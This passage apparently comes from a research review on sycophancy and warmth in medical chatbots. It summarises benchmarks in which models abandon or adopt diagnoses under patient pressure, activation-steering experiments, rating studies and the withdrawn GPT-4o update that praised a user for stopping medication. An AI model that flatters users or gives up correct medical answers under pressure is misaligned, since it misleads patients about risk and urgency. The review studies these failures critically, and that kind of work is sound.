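### Patients who suggest a diagnosis

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on newer models. Nine models were given 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted three times on a diagnosis without reporting any new symptoms. The suggested diagnosis could be correct, wrong but plausible, unrelated to the case or made up. After each message, the model ranked its five most likely diagnoses.

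When patients wrongly suggested a specific disease, models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the suggestion was plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rates of the nine models for plausible wrong suggestions, at 10.7% and 15.7%. They accepted made-up diseases in 0% and 2.8% of conversations, whereas the older Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. A medical version of Gemma accepted made-up diseases in 26.2% of conversations, so medical training seems to reduce the problem but not solve it.

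Claude's strong result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding, since the model and the test were different, but it means their ranking of companies is a poor guide to current models.

Models often gave up their diagnosis without adopting the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations with a plausible wrong suggestion, far more often than it accepted the suggestion. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease also prompted more changes than most of the patients who argued for one. The models seem to have responded mainly to the disagreement itself. Some of these changes may have corrected a mistake, especially on the harder cases, but the patient had given no new medical reason to reconsider.

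One simulated patient was anxious and cited websites, another avoided a frightening diagnosis, and a third claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. The third patient was especially persuasive and got models to accept a wrong belief 43.0% of the time. The patients differed in their arguments as well as their feelings, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to emotion.

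### Detecting softened answers

The main results of these studies don't count softened answers as a separate kind of failure. On Kim and colleagues' research questions, moving from "yes" to "maybe" counts as a change, just like moving from "yes" to "no". On their clinical cases, a model could keep its diagnosis, add that the condition was probably nothing to worry about, and still count as having resisted.

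Manoranjan and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Such ratings can reveal some softening. If a model's confidence falls from 5 to 2 after a patient objects without giving new evidence, it has softened its answer even if the diagnosis stays the same. Urgency needs a separate score, which researchers could get by asking readers how soon they would seek help after reading each reply and comparing their answers with what a doctor would advise.

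### Staying firm in a kind tone

A chatbot's reply can be sympathetic without changing the medical answer. Kim and colleagues found phrases such as "You're absolutely right" in both models that kept their answers and models that dropped them. Gemini models tended to acknowledge the objection and then explain why the answer still stood, while Claude models tended to add arguments for the user's view. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the user's point that a tumour mostly affects younger people, then explained why the diagnosis still fitted an older patient. These observations come from reading examples and don't prove that the pattern of the reply makes models keep their answers, but they show that the same kind of warm opening can precede opposite medical content.

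Instructions can help too. Shi and colleagues' accuracy-first prompt allowed warmth but forbade agreeing with wrong claims or hedging correct answers. Compared with their minimal prompt, it raised Llama-8B's honesty score on MASK from 0.50 to 0.85 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.12 to 0.66. But it did not eliminate sycophancy. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, Llama-8B still sided with the user 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

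*MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of 600 five-turn conversations with insistent patients, also found that prompting only partly prevents unsafe agreement. One instruction in *MedPRESS* tells the model to ignore any further comments, opinions or corrections from the user about the medical question. A model that followed this strictly would be hard to talk out of a correct answer, but it might also ignore a patient who added, "I forgot to mention that I take warfarin."

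## Why warmth and error might be linked

Fine-tuning for warmth made several models less accurate, and stronger requests for empathy led an editing model to add more unsupported facts. There are at least four possible explanations for a link between a kind tone and errors like these, and they predict different patterns.

| Possible cause | When errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
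| In human writing, kindness often comes with softened truths | Mainly when the truth is unwelcome | Training examples that are both kind and honest |
| People who rate replies prefer kind ones to correct ones | After training on ratings, and more in some companies' models than others | Rating accuracy separately |
| Sympathy takes extra sentences, which bring extra claims | In the added material, especially in longer replies | A ban on new facts and a limit on length |
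| Some comforting phrases are medical claims | Whenever the comfort doesn't fit the facts | Comforting the patient in other words |

### Softened truths in human writing

People soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models learn this pattern from their training text, so training a model to sound warm also makes it more accommodating. This fits their finding that warm models did worst with sad or mistaken users, but it fits less well with the extra errors on plain questions, where the user's feelings were not at stake.

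*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B would agree with opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. When the prompt cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation, it usually agreed with both sides on seven of 25 topics. Its agreement on those seven topics averaged 93%, compared with 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the model had to answer as an expert. The friendly prompt also asked for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis, so friendliness may not be the only cause. Even as a friend, the model rejected plainly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, at least 94% of the time.

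Newer models can also be warm without endorsing a user's mistakes. To build a dataset, Ogasawara and colleagues had models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 1,000 prompts in five tones from very cold to very warm. The facts, advice, certainty and degree of agreement had to stay the same in all five. GPT-6 Astra checked the replies against a specification for each prompt and found that 94.7% kept every required fact. In the 503 cases where the user was wrong, it found no reply that endorsed the mistake, at any level of warmth. A model did the checking, and the replies weren't specifically medical, but the result suggests that clear instructions can overcome any habit of pairing warmth with agreement that models learned from human writing.

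### Ratings that reward kindness

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that human raters reward warmth over correctness, and that models trained on their choices learn to put harmony first. A direct test would compare the same model before and after this training. Ibrahim and colleagues started with finished chatbots, so their experiment can't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of human writing.

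Models sometimes prefer the kinder of two replies to the better reasoned one. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, had twelve models choose between a principled reply and a sycophantic one for 420 prompts. When models chose wrongly, they sometimes picked a politer reply over a more direct and factually better one, and sometimes a reassuring reply over a more rigorous one. Training on ratings that share this preference would produce these errors, but the results don't show where the preference came from.

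Differences between companies' models are another clue. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Adil (2026) challenged two models' correct answers to general knowledge questions. Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer 52.4% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting, and 37.8% of the time when the user asked if it was sure. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched less often when the user said the answer was upsetting (37.7%) than when the user asked if it was sure (49.7%). Aamir and Adil suggest that the two companies' later training rewarded different kinds of deference. If the cause were only a habit common to all human writing, the models would probably have responded more alike, though they also learned from different collections of text.

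### Sympathy that brings extra claims

A model needs something to be sympathetic about when it writes a sympathetic reply, and it may make that up. This fits Luo and colleagues' editing experiment, in which most of the clinical errors were things the model had added, such as an offer of another appointment.

Extra text doesn't explain the fine-tuning results, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors than the originals despite writing shorter replies. The test also scored only whether the models answered exam questions correctly, so an invented follow-up appointment wouldn't have counted as an error.

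### When comfort is a medical claim

A patient who hears "try not to worry" from a medical source will reasonably conclude that the risk is low, even though the phrase is advice about a feeling. That conclusion is correct for someone with a harmless bruise but false for someone who has taken ibuprofen with warfarin for two days, and it could persuade that person to wait instead of calling a pharmacist. Because the phrase conveys how likely harm is and how urgently the patient should act, it is part of the reply's medical content, and no training method can make it accurate for the patient taking warfarin.

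The counter-argument is that empathy doesn't require reassurance. A chatbot can say "That sounds frightening" without losing accuracy, because the sentence describes the patient's situation and makes no claim about the disease. It is equally true whether the risk of bleeding is one in ten or one in a million.

Both points are right, but they apply to different phrases. A phrase is content if it could mislead when the medical facts change but the patient's feelings stay the same.

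| Phrase | Could different medical facts make it misleading? |
|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening" | No |
| "I'm sorry your knee has been so painful" | No |
| "Try not to worry" | Yes, if the risk is high |
| "You're right to be worried" | Yes, if the risk is low |
| "We'll get this sorted out" | Yes, if the condition can't be cured |

Some sympathetic phrases are ambiguous. "Your fear is understandable" could mean that anyone would feel this way or that the danger is real. A chatbot can prevent the misunderstanding by stating the risk in the next sentence. A phrase that is harmless in itself can also mislead if the chatbot offers it instead of a needed warning.

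A chatbot can't truthfully tell a patient in danger that the danger is small, even if nothing else would comfort them as much, so no method can remove this trade-off between accuracy and comfort. How large the trade-off looks depends on how empathy is measured. Lai and colleagues' judge, for example, scored empathy partly on reassuring language, so an honest warning could lower the score even if the patient felt well understood.

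### How activation steering works

Researchers have also looked for the link inside models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes, without retraining it. To make a model warmer, a researcher would:

1. Collect warm texts and cold texts.
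2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the cold average from the warm average to get a direction, *w*.
4. Add a multiple of *w* to the activations at that layer during generation.

In symbols, with *h* for the activations and α for the strength:

*w* = mean(*h* for warm texts) − mean(*h* for cold texts)

*h′* = *h* + α*w*

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for warm texts and (1, 1) for cold ones. The direction would be the difference, (4, 1), and steering with α = 0.5 would add (2, 0.5) to the activations. A negative α would make the model colder.

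The warmth direction captures every average difference between the warm and cold texts, including unintended ones. In Ogasawara and colleagues' dataset, the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of prompts, so their warmth direction may partly be a length direction. If the warm texts in another dataset agreed with users more often, adding the resulting direction would probably make the model more agreeable too.

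Researchers can also use a direction to detect warmth, by measuring how far along it a text's activations lie. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen warm text scores higher than a randomly chosen cold one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One empathy direction or several

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defined empathy as willingness to put a task aside to help someone, and treated it as a single direction in a model's activations. The best detectors in three small models scored at least 0.996, but the test had only 30 texts. Steering was less reliable than detection. It worked about two-thirds of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3, and subtracting the direction in the third model, Dolphin, produced blank or repetitive output. Based on the scores, Cadile also suggested that the Phi-3 detector might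 be measuring a lack of focus on the task. A health chatbot steered along such a direction could become kinder by neglecting the medical question.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, looked for three directions instead:

- reacting to the person's emotions
- interpreting their situation
- inviting them to say more

Steering along each direction raised the matching score in all three models tested, but it often changed the other scores too. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction for inviting people to say more raised that score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.23. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may replace sympathetic sentences. For a health chatbot, some of those questions would be medically important, such as what else the patient is taking. A single empathy score could rise because the chatbot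 expressed more sympathy, even if it asked fewer useful questions.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) found that steering had a limited effect on emotional empathy. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the steering direction raised the empathy score by 26% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral messages. The increase was 8% of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in Gemma 2 9B. A classifier gave these scores. Six volunteers couldn't reliably pick out replies that Jisun had designed to be warmer, so their judgments couldn't confirm that people would notice the change.

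Steering had no measurable effect on understanding, the other kind of empathy that Jisun studied. This doesn't show that steering failed, because the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish replies that were equally warm and differed only in how well they showed understanding of the person.

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) report a small experiment, one of the few to include a question with a checkable answer. They changed one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional character more distant. Asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials. The steered character answered correctly in three of six and avoided the question in the other three, with replies such as "Who cares about math". The steering seems to have affected the character's willingness to answer rather than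 its arithmetic, although six trials are too few to establish that. On ordinary tasks without the character, the same steering made replies slightly less warm and hardly changed their quality.

### Steering warmth and sycophancy together

Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether steering could make Llama 2 7B warm without making it sycophantic. The table shows the percentage scores for warmth and sycophancy. For the last row, they made the warmth and sycophancy directions orthogonal, so that a shift along one no longer included a shift along the other.

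| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, original directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonal directions | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Sycophancy was already so high that adding warmth could increase it only slightly. Reducing sycophancy cut warmth by more than half. Making the directions orthogonal recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model still ended up colder than it began.

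The researchers attribute the remaining loss to an overlap between the model's representations of high sycophancy and low warmth. But that overlap seems like it should have the opposite effect, since moving the model away from sycophancy would also move it away from coldness, so the cause is still unclear. Llama 2 is also an old model, and current models may not have the same difficulty combining the two qualities.

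### Reducing sycophancy without losing correct agreement

A health chatbot should stop agreeing with patients who are wrong and keep agreeing with those who are right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models handle these two kinds of agreement separately, using arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly. Agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 counted as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing that it is 6 counted as genuine agreement. They also studied excessive praise, such as "You are brilliant".

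The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. So the model seems to represent agreement in general first, and only later whether the user is right. Praise had a separate direction throughout.

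Steering was selective too. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's manner without changing its answers, although praise is closer to flattery than to empathy. However, the models almost never agreed with false claims to begin with, so the main experiment made them more sycophantic, whereas developers need to make them less so.

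Buchan tried the reverse in Llama-3-8B and got a worse result. Adding a direction that ran from agreement to disagreement reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements by 14%. The two kinds of agreement had started at similar levels. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism.

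The damage was greater with a neutral prompt. At half the strength, agreement with correct statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. That is worrying for health services, which are more likely to use a neutral prompt than to tell a chatbot to act like a casual friend.

The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan calls such a distinction readable but not writable. A test that included only false statements would have missed the problem.

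The two studies built their directions differently, which may explain the conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so nothing in the method kept the direction from affecting correct agreement too. Buchan also steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement separate clearly only in later layers.

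The answer may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the internal directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B the two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either one affected both behaviours. In Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was −0.11, and each direction worked much better on its own behaviour. Using two separate directions in Llama reduced sycophancy on opinions to 7%, versus 14% with a single combined direction. A developer who finds a clean separation in one model therefore can't assume it exists in another.

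Some models may have no usable direction. Aamir and Adil looked for one that would predict whether two very small models were about to abandon a correct answer. On questions they had held back, the direction they found had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. It had scored 0.81 in a pilot with 52 conversations, but they had tested it on the same conversations they used to compute it.

With more data, the scores on held-back questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 that Aamir and Adil had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same method perfectly detected whether a user had objected at all, so it could find a strong direction when one existed. Aamir and Adil note that larger models, other parts of the network or more complex patterns might still give a better signal.

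*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports more success at steering whether a model gives in. The most effective of three directions came from replies with explicit wording, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". Because of that wording, the direction could also capture polite agreement in general, so it would be a good candidate for Buchan's test with users who are right.

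### What separate directions would prove

None of these steering experiments scored medical answers for accuracy, and Buchan's statement about vaccines came closest. The experiments also used mostly small models, so they provide little evidence about how a current health chatbot would behave.

Buchan's result shows that finding two different directions is not enough to establish that developers can control two qualities separately. Better evidence would be changing each quality while the other stays the same. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, and Baez and colleagues use it as their standard. It would prove that separate control is possible in the model and at the strengths tested.

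Separate control may be possible even if the directions overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't fully separate warmth from sycophancy by steering Llama 2, but the newer models that wrote their dataset separated the two by following instructions.

A medical version of these experiments would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could add a warmth direction to a current open model's activations at several strengths and have the model answer patients' written questions, including some from patients whose beliefs are correct. Doctors would grade the medical content, with urgency scored separately, and patients would rate the empathy. The researchers should also test random directions of the same size, because disturbing a model's activations in any direction can make it less accurate.

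## What patients and clinicians report, and what happened in use

Benchmarks and steering experiments leave out the people who read a chatbot's replies. Since 2023, many studies have asked patients and clinicians to rate these replies, usually alongside a doctor's answer to the same question. Chatbots often score higher than doctors for both empathy and quality. These studies don't show whether making a chatbot warmer reduces its accuracy, because they compare it with a doctor rather than with a warmer version of itself.

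### Chatbots against doctors

The best-known comparison is by Ayers and colleagues (2023), who collected 195 questions that people had asked doctors on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, give the main results:

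| | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Replies rated good or very good in quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

Ayers and colleagues asked for a single rating of quality and did not check accuracy separately, so a fluent reply with a mistake could have scored well. The doctors were also answering strangers on a forum rather than their own patients.

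Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of the questions and 1,454 adults in the United States. ChatGPT's replies again scored higher for empathy, at 3.25 out of 5 against 2.60 for the doctors' replies. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply also rated what it contained. The biggest difference was that the doctors' replies seemed much more hurried. ChatGPT's had more validation and reassurance, but also more biomedical information and more encouragement to follow up, so the two sets differed in medical content as well as tone.

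In one of the questions, a frightened 28-year-old being checked for a narrowed aorta had read that people not treated for it in infancy live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety, described the condition and suggested a mental health professional, but it never corrected the misunderstanding, though doing so would have comforted the patient most.

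Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found that chatbots scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on empathy (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). That is a large effect, but results varied a lot between studies. In one study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50. Another, on inflammatory bowel disease, found practically no difference (3.98 against 3.95 out of 5). The pooled figure may not include that result, because the paper lists the four studies differently in two places. None of the ten studies in the review was a randomised trial, and none followed patients over repeated exchanges.

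### Cancer patients who preferred their doctors

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, found a very different pattern. They gave GPT-4 the questions from 4,257 written consultations between Chinese cancer patients and their oncologists. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients then rated the replies. The table shows the share of replies that each group rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

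| Raters | Type of question | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | Explaining symptoms or results | 6% | 76% |
| Oncologists | Treatment decisions | 30% | 47% |
| Patients | Explaining symptoms or results | 62% | 57% |
| Patients | Treatment decisions | 70% | 17% |

Taken alone, oncologists' responses would suggest that GPT-4 had solved the problem of empathy, while patients' responses would suggest keeping it away from treatment decisions.

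On those decisions, patients found 93% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. They also found GPT-4's replies less complete. Yet the oncologists judged 98.0% of the doctors' replies and 96.9% of GPT-4's fully accurate, so accuracy can't easily explain the difference in trust. Perhaps GPT-4 described the options when patients wanted someone to recommend one. Bai and colleagues had not instructed it to act as an oncologist.

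The thousands of ratings also come from very few people. Each patient on the panel rated replies to about 426 consultations, unpaid. A different group of 20 volunteers might have different preferences.

People don't always prefer the more empathetic reply, either. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a study of Chinese-language questions about autism, ChatGPT scored 3.64 for empathy and doctors scored 3.13. According to Richter and colleagues, evaluators still preferred the doctors' answers more often (46.9% of the time, versus 34.9% for ChatGPT's) and rated them more useful.

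### Longer replies

A longer reply has room for more facts and more sympathy, so it can score higher on both, even if adding more of one to a reply of fixed length would mean cutting the other.

*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, 2026) compared replies to 100 questions from a telehealth website. Doctors' replies averaged 194 words, GPT-4o's 477 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 889. The chatbots' replies were also harder to read. Two coders labelled the emotion in each sentence, then ranked the emotions in each reply by how much of the text each took up. Neutral information ranked first in all the doctors' replies and in 99 of 100 from each chatbot. The abstract gives anger as the leading emotion in the two exceptions, but the results section gives fear, which makes more sense because both replies told the patient to seek care immediately.

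The differences were in the emotions that came second and third. The odds that fear came second were 3.3 times as high for Gemini as for the doctors, and the odds that hope came second were 80% lower for ChatGPT. Gemini was also more likely to have compassion in third place. A short reply may have no second or third emotion, so some of the chatbots' wider emotional range probably comes from the length of their replies.

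The labels also overlap with medical content. The coding rules classify a sentence saying that a swallowed toothpick can be dangerous as fear, and one saying that an ointment will help prevent scarring as hope. A developer couldn't remove all the "fear" from Gemini's replies without removing warnings.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when someone's overall impression of a thing influences how they rate its particular qualities. Ruben and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence of this, because they chose at random whether to tell readers that a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply, so some readers were told the wrong author.

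| Real author | Author readers believed | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Chatbot | Doctor | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |

People rated the same reply higher on all three measures when they believed a doctor had written it. Some of this effect is reasonable, since a doctor's name is evidence that the advice is sound. But it means a quality rating doesn't measure the medical content alone. The real author still affected ratings more than the label did, by about a point for empathy.

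The estimate of the label's effect may be slightly inaccurate. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who misremembered who had supposedly written the reply. After exclusions, the two groups told it was a chatbot had 476 people and the other two had 978, so many more people were probably excluded from the chatbot groups. The people who remained may therefore not be comparable across groups.

### Accuracy differences too small to detect

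Many studies report that a chatbot was more empathetic and that accuracy "did not differ significantly". In a small study, the second result can easily mean there was too little data to detect a difference.

In *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), 12 volunteers played emergency patients, each consulting ChatGPT once and a doctor once. A moderator passed on all messages as text so the volunteers couldn't tell which was which. A professor of emergency medicine gave ChatGPT 4.50 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors 1.75. Their scores for clinical accuracy, 3.75 and 3.33, did not differ significantly.

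Park and colleagues calculated that the accuracy comparison had a statistical power of only 0.22, so a real difference of the size they observed would reach significance about one time in five. With 12 consultations on each side and scores this variable, the true gap would have to be about 0.9 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore compatible with ChatGPT being clearly more accurate than the doctors or slightly less accurate.

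*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which 49 health professionals found GPT-3.5's replies more empathetic than doctors' and no less accurate. But the study included only ten replies from each source. That is too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes, however many people rate them, because a model that makes a serious mistake once in 50 replies will usually make none in ten.

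### Whether readers notice wrong answers

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that patients can't spot bad advice, which would make a kind but inaccurate chatbot more dangerous. In the study, GPT-4 answered 100 questions from a German health website, and 64 patients rated its answers. Three specialists in the relevant field also checked each answer for potentially harmful advice.

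Sixteen of the answers were flagged by at least one specialist. The specialists rated these lower than the rest for correctness (3.84 against 4.62 out of 5) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients rated them just as useful and empathetic as the others. Some of the problems would have been hard for patients to notice, since they would have needed to know, for example, that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

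The finding is less alarming because in 15 of the 16 cases only one of the three specialists saw possible harm, and because the website's own doctors gave potentially harmful advice more often than GPT-4 did.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, come closer to isolating the effect of correctness. Four doctors sorted a model's answers into high and low accuracy, and members of the public rated some of each, along with answers by doctors. The three sets didn't differ significantly in length, readability or how positive the wording was, so these probably don't explain the ratings. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were similarly willing to follow them. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the doctors had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so some may have been vague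 rather than wrong.

Neither study varied tone, so neither can show whether warmth makes errors harder to notice. Testing that would require showing each reader one of four versions of a reply (cold or warm, accurate or wrong) and asking what they would do next, which matters more than how they rate it. If 40% of people who read the cold, wrong reply about warfarin would carry on taking ibuprofen, reliably detecting a rise to 50% with the warm, wrong reply would take about 390 readers per version. The experiment would also need a range of medical questions, because some errors are much easier to spot than others.

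### What caregivers value in a reply

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 caregivers of children to rate GPT-4o's answers about childhood infections. GPT-4o had answered each question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most, and nearly half gave empathy low importance.

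Their ratings of the answers suggested different priorities. The table shows how much the odds of a higher overall satisfaction rating rose with each extra point on one quality when the others stayed the same.

| Quality, as caregivers perceived it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy or warmth | 1.48 |
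| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (not significant) |

Empathy mattered more than the caregivers had expected, but less than useful advice. "Accuracy" measured how correct an answer seemed to a parent, so the table can't show whether parents were more satisfied with medically correct answers. Parents who were satisfied with an answer may also have rated it higher on everything else, a halo effect.

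Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality. In their comments, 77 complained of too little warmth and 37 of too much. One did not want an urgent answer from something "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table" and said that artificial sympathy made the information less believable. For readers like this, warmth makes an accurate answer seem less accurate, which is the reverse of the halo effect. No single tone will suit everyone, and this is an argument for letting patients choose the tone, provided that the advice stays the same.

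Many of the complaints about missing detail concerned urgency. Caregivers wanted to know which symptoms to watch for and when to see a doctor. One pointed out that vague guidance could keep a parent at home with a child who should already be in an emergency department.

### AI drafts in hospital inboxes

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write a new reply.

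Clinicians have left most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system for almost a year, and they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in other hospitals also rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time, though many clinicians felt the drafts made the work easier.

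In New York, clinicians' use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its prompts. Such records are good evidence of how often clinicians use a tool, but without a comparison group they can't show why use changed. The better prompts may have helped, or clinicians may have got used to the drafts. They also can't show whether tone played any part, since a clinician might reject a draft because it is wrong, too long or too gushing.

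*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the contents of drafts and clinicians' replies, using primary care messages from a US hospital. No patient received the drafts. The table shows the share of replies that contained each element. The unadapted models had only a basic prompt. Fine-tuning used 144,000 past exchanges, and preference training used pairs of replies built around elements like these.

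| Element | Clinicians | Unadapted models | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |

The unadapted models sounded kind and gave plenty of medical opinions, but they rarely asked the patient questions. A patient who reports knee pain may need to be asked whether they take warfarin before getting any advice about painkillers. Asking questions is also part of clinical empathy. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) found a similar gap in another set of primary care drafts, which were respectful but weak at asking follow-up questions and responding to emotion.

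Training greatly changed the medical content, and nearly all the drafts still contained some empathy. This suggests that developers can change a draft's medical content without losing the sympathetic sentences. But the table shows only whether a reply had any empathetic element, so "Sorry to hear that" would count as much as a reply that made a patient feel understood.

Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that drafts from the best models would reduce clinicians' editing by 25–26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by only 24%, so heavy editing often reflects personal preference and is a poor measure of error.

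Access to the patient's records may improve both content and perceived empathy. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared drafts from Epic, a medical records software company, with drafts from two systems that the Mayo Clinic manages. In the clinic's systems, one model searched the patient's records and another wrote the reply. Six clinicians, who didn't know which system wrote each draft, thought that about 70% of the clinic's drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The clinic's drafts had a larger lead on completeness and empathy than on correctness. A reply that refers to the patient's own treatment may feel more caring, but the systems also used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

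The clinicians agreed with one another more about empathy (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about correctness (0.25), although correctness seems the more objective quality. The low agreement on correctness may be partly because most drafts scored well, which left little variation for an agreement statistic to measure. Still, it is a reason not to treat a few clinicians' accuracy ratings as the truth.

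Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors in the drafts. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues gave 20 doctors a simulated inbox in which some drafts contained errors. The doctors sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The experiment didn't compare warm drafts with neutral ones, so it can't show whether a pleasant tone made the errors easier to miss.

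### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became very sycophantic. Users shared examples of it praising terrible ideas. In one, it said it was proud of a person who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

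A thumbs-up, like the ratings in the studies of chatbots and doctors, records whether someone liked a reply, not whether it was true. OpenAI's early user tests had the same limitation as its new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

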